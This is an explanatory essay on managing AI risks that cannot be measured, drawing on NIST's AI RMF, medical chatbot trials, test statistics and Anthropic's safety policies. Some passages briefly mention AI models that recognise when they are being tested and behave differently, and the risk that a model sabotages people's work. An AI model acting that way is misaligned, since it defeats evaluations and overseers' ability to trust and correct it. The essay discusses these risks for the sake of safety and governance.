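An older system had both problems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a warning model from the health records company Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 7% of hospital stays. The model caught a third of the cases, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

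With chatbots, the results also depend on what users type and what they do with the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Three groups of participants each got help from a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

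When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, that fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone selected the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

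The conversations help to explain both drops. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants added symptoms later. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, but only 34% of these were correct, and participants were not much better at choosing among them. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

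Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models scored above 80% in several cases where participants using them scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

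The participants were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and the 2024 trial used models that are now far out of date. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will do better too. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the error rates of today's chatbots, but good evidence that a test without users can miss a large part of the risk. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

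### Testing with people and monitoring after launch

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) includes people in its tests. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. The first two are model testing, which checks that an application can do what its developer claims, and red teaming. The third, field testing, looks for good and bad effects when people use the application normally, in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions".

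For the pilot, ARIA 0.1, five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Annotators assessed the conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. NIST combined these assessments and the questionnaire answers in "measurement trees", which summarise many measurements in a form analysts can adapt.

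NIST concluded in November 2025 that the three levels can produce both expert judgements and users' impressions, and that the trees hold "great promise" for future evaluations. These are findings about the method. Seven applications are too few to establish how well a field test predicts harm after launch, and testers trying out a meal planner have less at stake than patients. A field test of the clinic's summary program could still reveal, for example, whether busy doctors check the summaries for mistakes, which a model test can't.

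After launch, an organisation can measure what happens to its own users. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for CAISI, examines the obstacles using a literature review and three workshops held in 2025. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. The paper proposes six kinds of monitoring, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The clinic could do some of this itself but would struggle to see effects that spread across many hospitals.

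iason, a consultancy that summarised the report, lists several technical difficulties. They include detecting drift (a change in a model's performance over time), piecing together logs from different systems, and collecting reliable "ground truth", meaning the correct answers against which to check a system.

The infection warning tool shows why ground truth is hard to get. Among 1,000 patients it raises 114 alarms, and doctors can follow these up to learn that 16 were right. To find the 4 infected patients it missed, they would have to test the other 886 or wait for someone to become seriously ill. A missed patient may go to a different hospital, which has no reason to tell the clinic, let alone the developer. Without deliberate follow-up, the clinic will have a good estimate of its false alarms but almost no information about its missed cases, which are more dangerous.

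## What should an organisation do about a risk it cannot measure?

The second item on NIST's list is emergent risks, which an organisation cannot measure until someone notices them. NIST suggests impact assessments, structured reviews of whom a system might affect and how, as one way to anticipate these risks. But Section 1.2.1 does not define "emergent", and people use the word in two senses.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

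In one sense, a risk is emergent if people notice it only once a system is in use. Suppose the clinic's doctors come to trust the summary program so much that they stop taking their own notes. If the program then invents a test result, they have no second record to check it against. The program has not changed, so repeating the developer's tests would not reveal the danger.

The other sense of "emergent" describes a property of a model that its developer did not intend or predict. UC Berkeley stressed this sense in its 2022 comments, which praised NIST's draft for recognising how hard it is to predict the ways large pre-trained models will fail. Several of the same researchers later adapted the AI RMF for developers of general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It states that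 emergent properties are more likely in large models than in small ones, and that dangerous ones may be difficult or impossible to detect. One of its examples is situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested.

The two senses call for different precautions. The clinic could discover its problem by watching how doctors work and asking them. A developer looking for unexpected abilities needs to probe the model before release. Barrett and colleagues recommend having red teams test early versions of a model and then the final one. They cite advice from the AI company Anthropic that experts should spend more than 100 hours with a model to learn what it can do in a single field. They also recommend deciding in advance which events would prompt a new assessment, such as a near miss, a failed safeguard or an ability that appears sooner than expected.

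The senses can overlap. A user might find a new kind of prompt that brings out an ability the model has had since training.

### What the framework asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that divides the framework's four functions into specific outcomes, covers unmeasured risks in several places. The instruction to stop comes from Section 1.2.3 of the framework, on ranking risks.

| Provision | What the organisation should do |
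|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choose metrics for the risks found in Map, starting with the most significant, and document any that it will not or cannot measure |
| Measure 2.6 | Demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance |
| Measure 3.2 | Consider ways to track risks that lack metrics or are hard to assess with current techniques |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether development or deployment should proceed |
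| Manage 2.3 | Follow set procedures when it discovers a previously unknown risk |
| Section 1.2.3 | Stop development and deployment safely where the risk is unacceptable |

The August 2022 draft of Measure 1.1 asked organisations to measure only the most significant risks. UC Berkeley objected that organisations might then ignore the others, some of which could be cheap to reduce. The final text covers all the risks listed in Map and uses significance only to decide which to measure first. In its online playbook, *Measure*, NIST adds that organisations should justify each decision not to measure. The justification makes the record more useful because it shows, for example, whether no method existed or the method was too expensive.

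Measure 3.2 is weaker because an organisation could consider ways to track a risk and adopt none of them. The playbook suggests bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), ways for people to challenge faulty outputs, user research, and discussions with affected communities. These methods can find examples of harm but are poor at showing how common it is. The playbook also suggests documenting how often hard-to-measure risks occur before deciding whether to proceed with a system's next version. In practice, that will often mean counting only the incidents that people report.

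Under Manage 1.2, organisations rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available, so a risk with no estimate of its likelihood can easily end up near the bottom. To prevent this, Barrett and colleagues tell developers not to ignore a risk "just because measurement would be difficult", especially if its effects could be severe or catastrophic. Developers should enter such a risk in a risk register (a running list of identified risks), describe it in words if they have no numbers, and return to it later.

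The strongest provision is to stop when a risk is unacceptable. NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The August draft referred to systems that present "the highest risk", which could be read as a comparison between systems, whereas whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept. Barrett and colleagues read the passage as a strong suggestion to treat catastrophic risks as unacceptable. It is unclear whether a catastrophic risk is "present" when experts suspect it but cannot measure it.

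NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable. It tells organisations to follow the laws and guidelines that apply to them and, where there are none, to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance themselves. It also concedes that where people have not worked out how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply.

### Who has to prove what?

ITI, whose letter probably prompted NIST's caveat about unmeasured risks, worried that people would treat missing data as a reason to halt a technology. The worry is reasonable, because data on a new technology are always scarce at first and some can come only from real use. A rule against using a technology until its risks have been measured could therefore prevent anyone from ever measuring them. But ITI still wanted organisations to have some guidance. In the same letter, it complained that the draft lacked criteria to help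 them set risk thresholds and urged NIST to develop some, but the final framework has none.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that before building or releasing a high-risk model, a developer would have to show a regulator that certain risks were below set thresholds. Industries such as nuclear power already work this way: a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper gives illustrative thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It does not derive these figures or give a time period for them.

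A developer could support its case with evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that some of this evidence was not available in 2024. Interpretability research had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and there were few formal guarantees of safety for the most advanced systems. A developer with a safe model could therefore fail the test because the science was immature. Wasil and colleagues would accept that outcome, since they regard poor understanding of a system as a source of risk in itself. ITI would see it as halting a technology for lack of data.

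Wasil and colleagues credit the AI RMF with giving people a common language for risk, and they strongly agree with the passage on stopping. But they object that companies are free to ignore it. The framework is voluntary and sets no threshold, so they argue that it should not replace binding regulation.

The AI RMF covers everything from spam filters to medical devices, while *Affirmative safety* deals only with advanced, high-risk systems. No single threshold would suit both a spam filter and a model that might help someone make a weapon, and a voluntary guide could not enforce one anyway. It therefore makes sense for NIST to leave thresholds to lawmakers and to people who know each sector. This argument is strong where they have set thresholds, but where they haven't, the organisation that stands to gain from a release also decides how much risk is reasonable and whether it has met its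 own standard. Measure 2.6 and *Affirmative safety* both call for the organisation to demonstrate safety. They differ mainly in who sets the threshold and whether anyone outside has to check.

NIST correctly cautions that an absence of measurements is not evidence of high or low risk. This caveat does not settle the dispute, because the organisation still has to decide whether to release the system, and the caveat gives no default for that decision.

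In a simple model, the right default depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefit. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and *H* the harm of releasing it if it is dangerous. Release does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, that is, if *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 9 times the benefit, release makes sense as long as *p* is below 10%. If it would be 9,999 times the benefit, *p* has to be below 1 in 10,000. Someone who can say only that *p* is "probably a few per cent" knows enough to favour release in the first case and has good reason to hold back in the second.

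ITI's letter mentions AI that looks for defects on a factory floor or analyses the weather, while Wasil and colleagues have biological weapons and loss of human control in mind. Each default is sensible for its own examples. The real disagreement is about general-purpose models, where experts dispute how bad the worst outcome could be and so cannot agree on *H* any more than on *p*. The model also leaves out that the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, and that an organisation usually has options between full release and none, such as releasing a system to a few users first.

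### How much can clean tests prove?

It may seem that enough testing would make the choice of default unnecessary. For rare failures, it takes a very large number of tests.

Suppose a company runs 300 independent tests on a system and finds no failures. If the system fails at a rate *r*, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives the same limit. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A system that fails once in every 200 uses has about a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests.

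| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 474,000 in total. Automated tests on that scale may be affordable, but if an expert needs ten minutes to judge each result, 300,000 tests would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. These figures assume that the tests represent real use, which they often do not.

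The last row of the table gives a failure rate per use, while the threshold of 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety* is for a catastrophe happening at all. If every failure were catastrophic, a system that met the per-use rate would still be expected to cause ten catastrophes in a million uses. Failures are rarely that serious, but a developer would need other evidence to get from a failure rate to the chance of a disaster, such as an analysis of what an attacker would still have to do after getting a harmful answer.

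A clean record is therefore good evidence that a system does not fail often, but it does little to show that the system will never fail. When even one failure would be intolerable, the organisation has to rely on a default.

### New York left the risk out

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits check for different outcomes by race, ethnicity or sex. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, reports Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that advocates asked why the law did not also cover characteristics such as disability, and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. The proceedings don't identify who told them this, so Givens's account is the only evidence here for the reason.

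Bias against disabled applicants is hard to measure. Disabilities vary widely, and many applicants don't disclose them, so an auditor may have only a handful of known cases for any one condition. But if the audit leaves disability out, an employer can publish reassuring results for a tool that screens out disabled applicants.

Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned at the same workshop against measuring the risks that are easiest to measure. She suggested prioritising those that could affect vulnerable people or large groups, and using surveys, interviews and tests with users where benchmarks don't work. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued that some information about a potentially significant risk is far better than none. An auditor could, for example, ask people who use screen readers to complete an application and record where the tool fails them. This could reveal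 a barrier that the employer can remove, though it would not produce a rate of discrimination.

### Anthropic assumed that the risk might be real

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, known as the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. The company was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky. It could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, so it chose to "bias towards caution".

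Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached certain capability thresholds, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below them. The company therefore had to apply the same safeguards whether it had found the risk or had failed to measure it. Anthropic also described its decision to apply them as a proactive step that the policy allowed, so it is not entirely clear whether the company considered itself obliged to act.

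The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The classifiers needed some extra computing power and could occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic could adopt this default partly because it had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared the safeguards for a future model that might need them, although the previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The company also reserved the right to relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

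Anthropic did not halt the technology, which ITI had feared people would do when data were missing. Wasil and colleagues would want a regulator to set the threshold and check the result, but none did. New York's omission put the burden of uncertainty on disabled applicants, who had no say in it, while Anthropic's default put much of the burden on the company and its customers. Either approach could fit the AI RMF if the organisation documented what it had not measured and decided that the remaining risk was within its tolerance.

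A company can also change its rules when it cannot make the measurements they require. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy mentioned a safety buffer, meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a much larger model reached a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It had instead relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal and revised the policy to reflect the problem.

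Measurement has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy, which now provides for regular reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. An April update gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, the latest as of July 2026, took effect on May 26.
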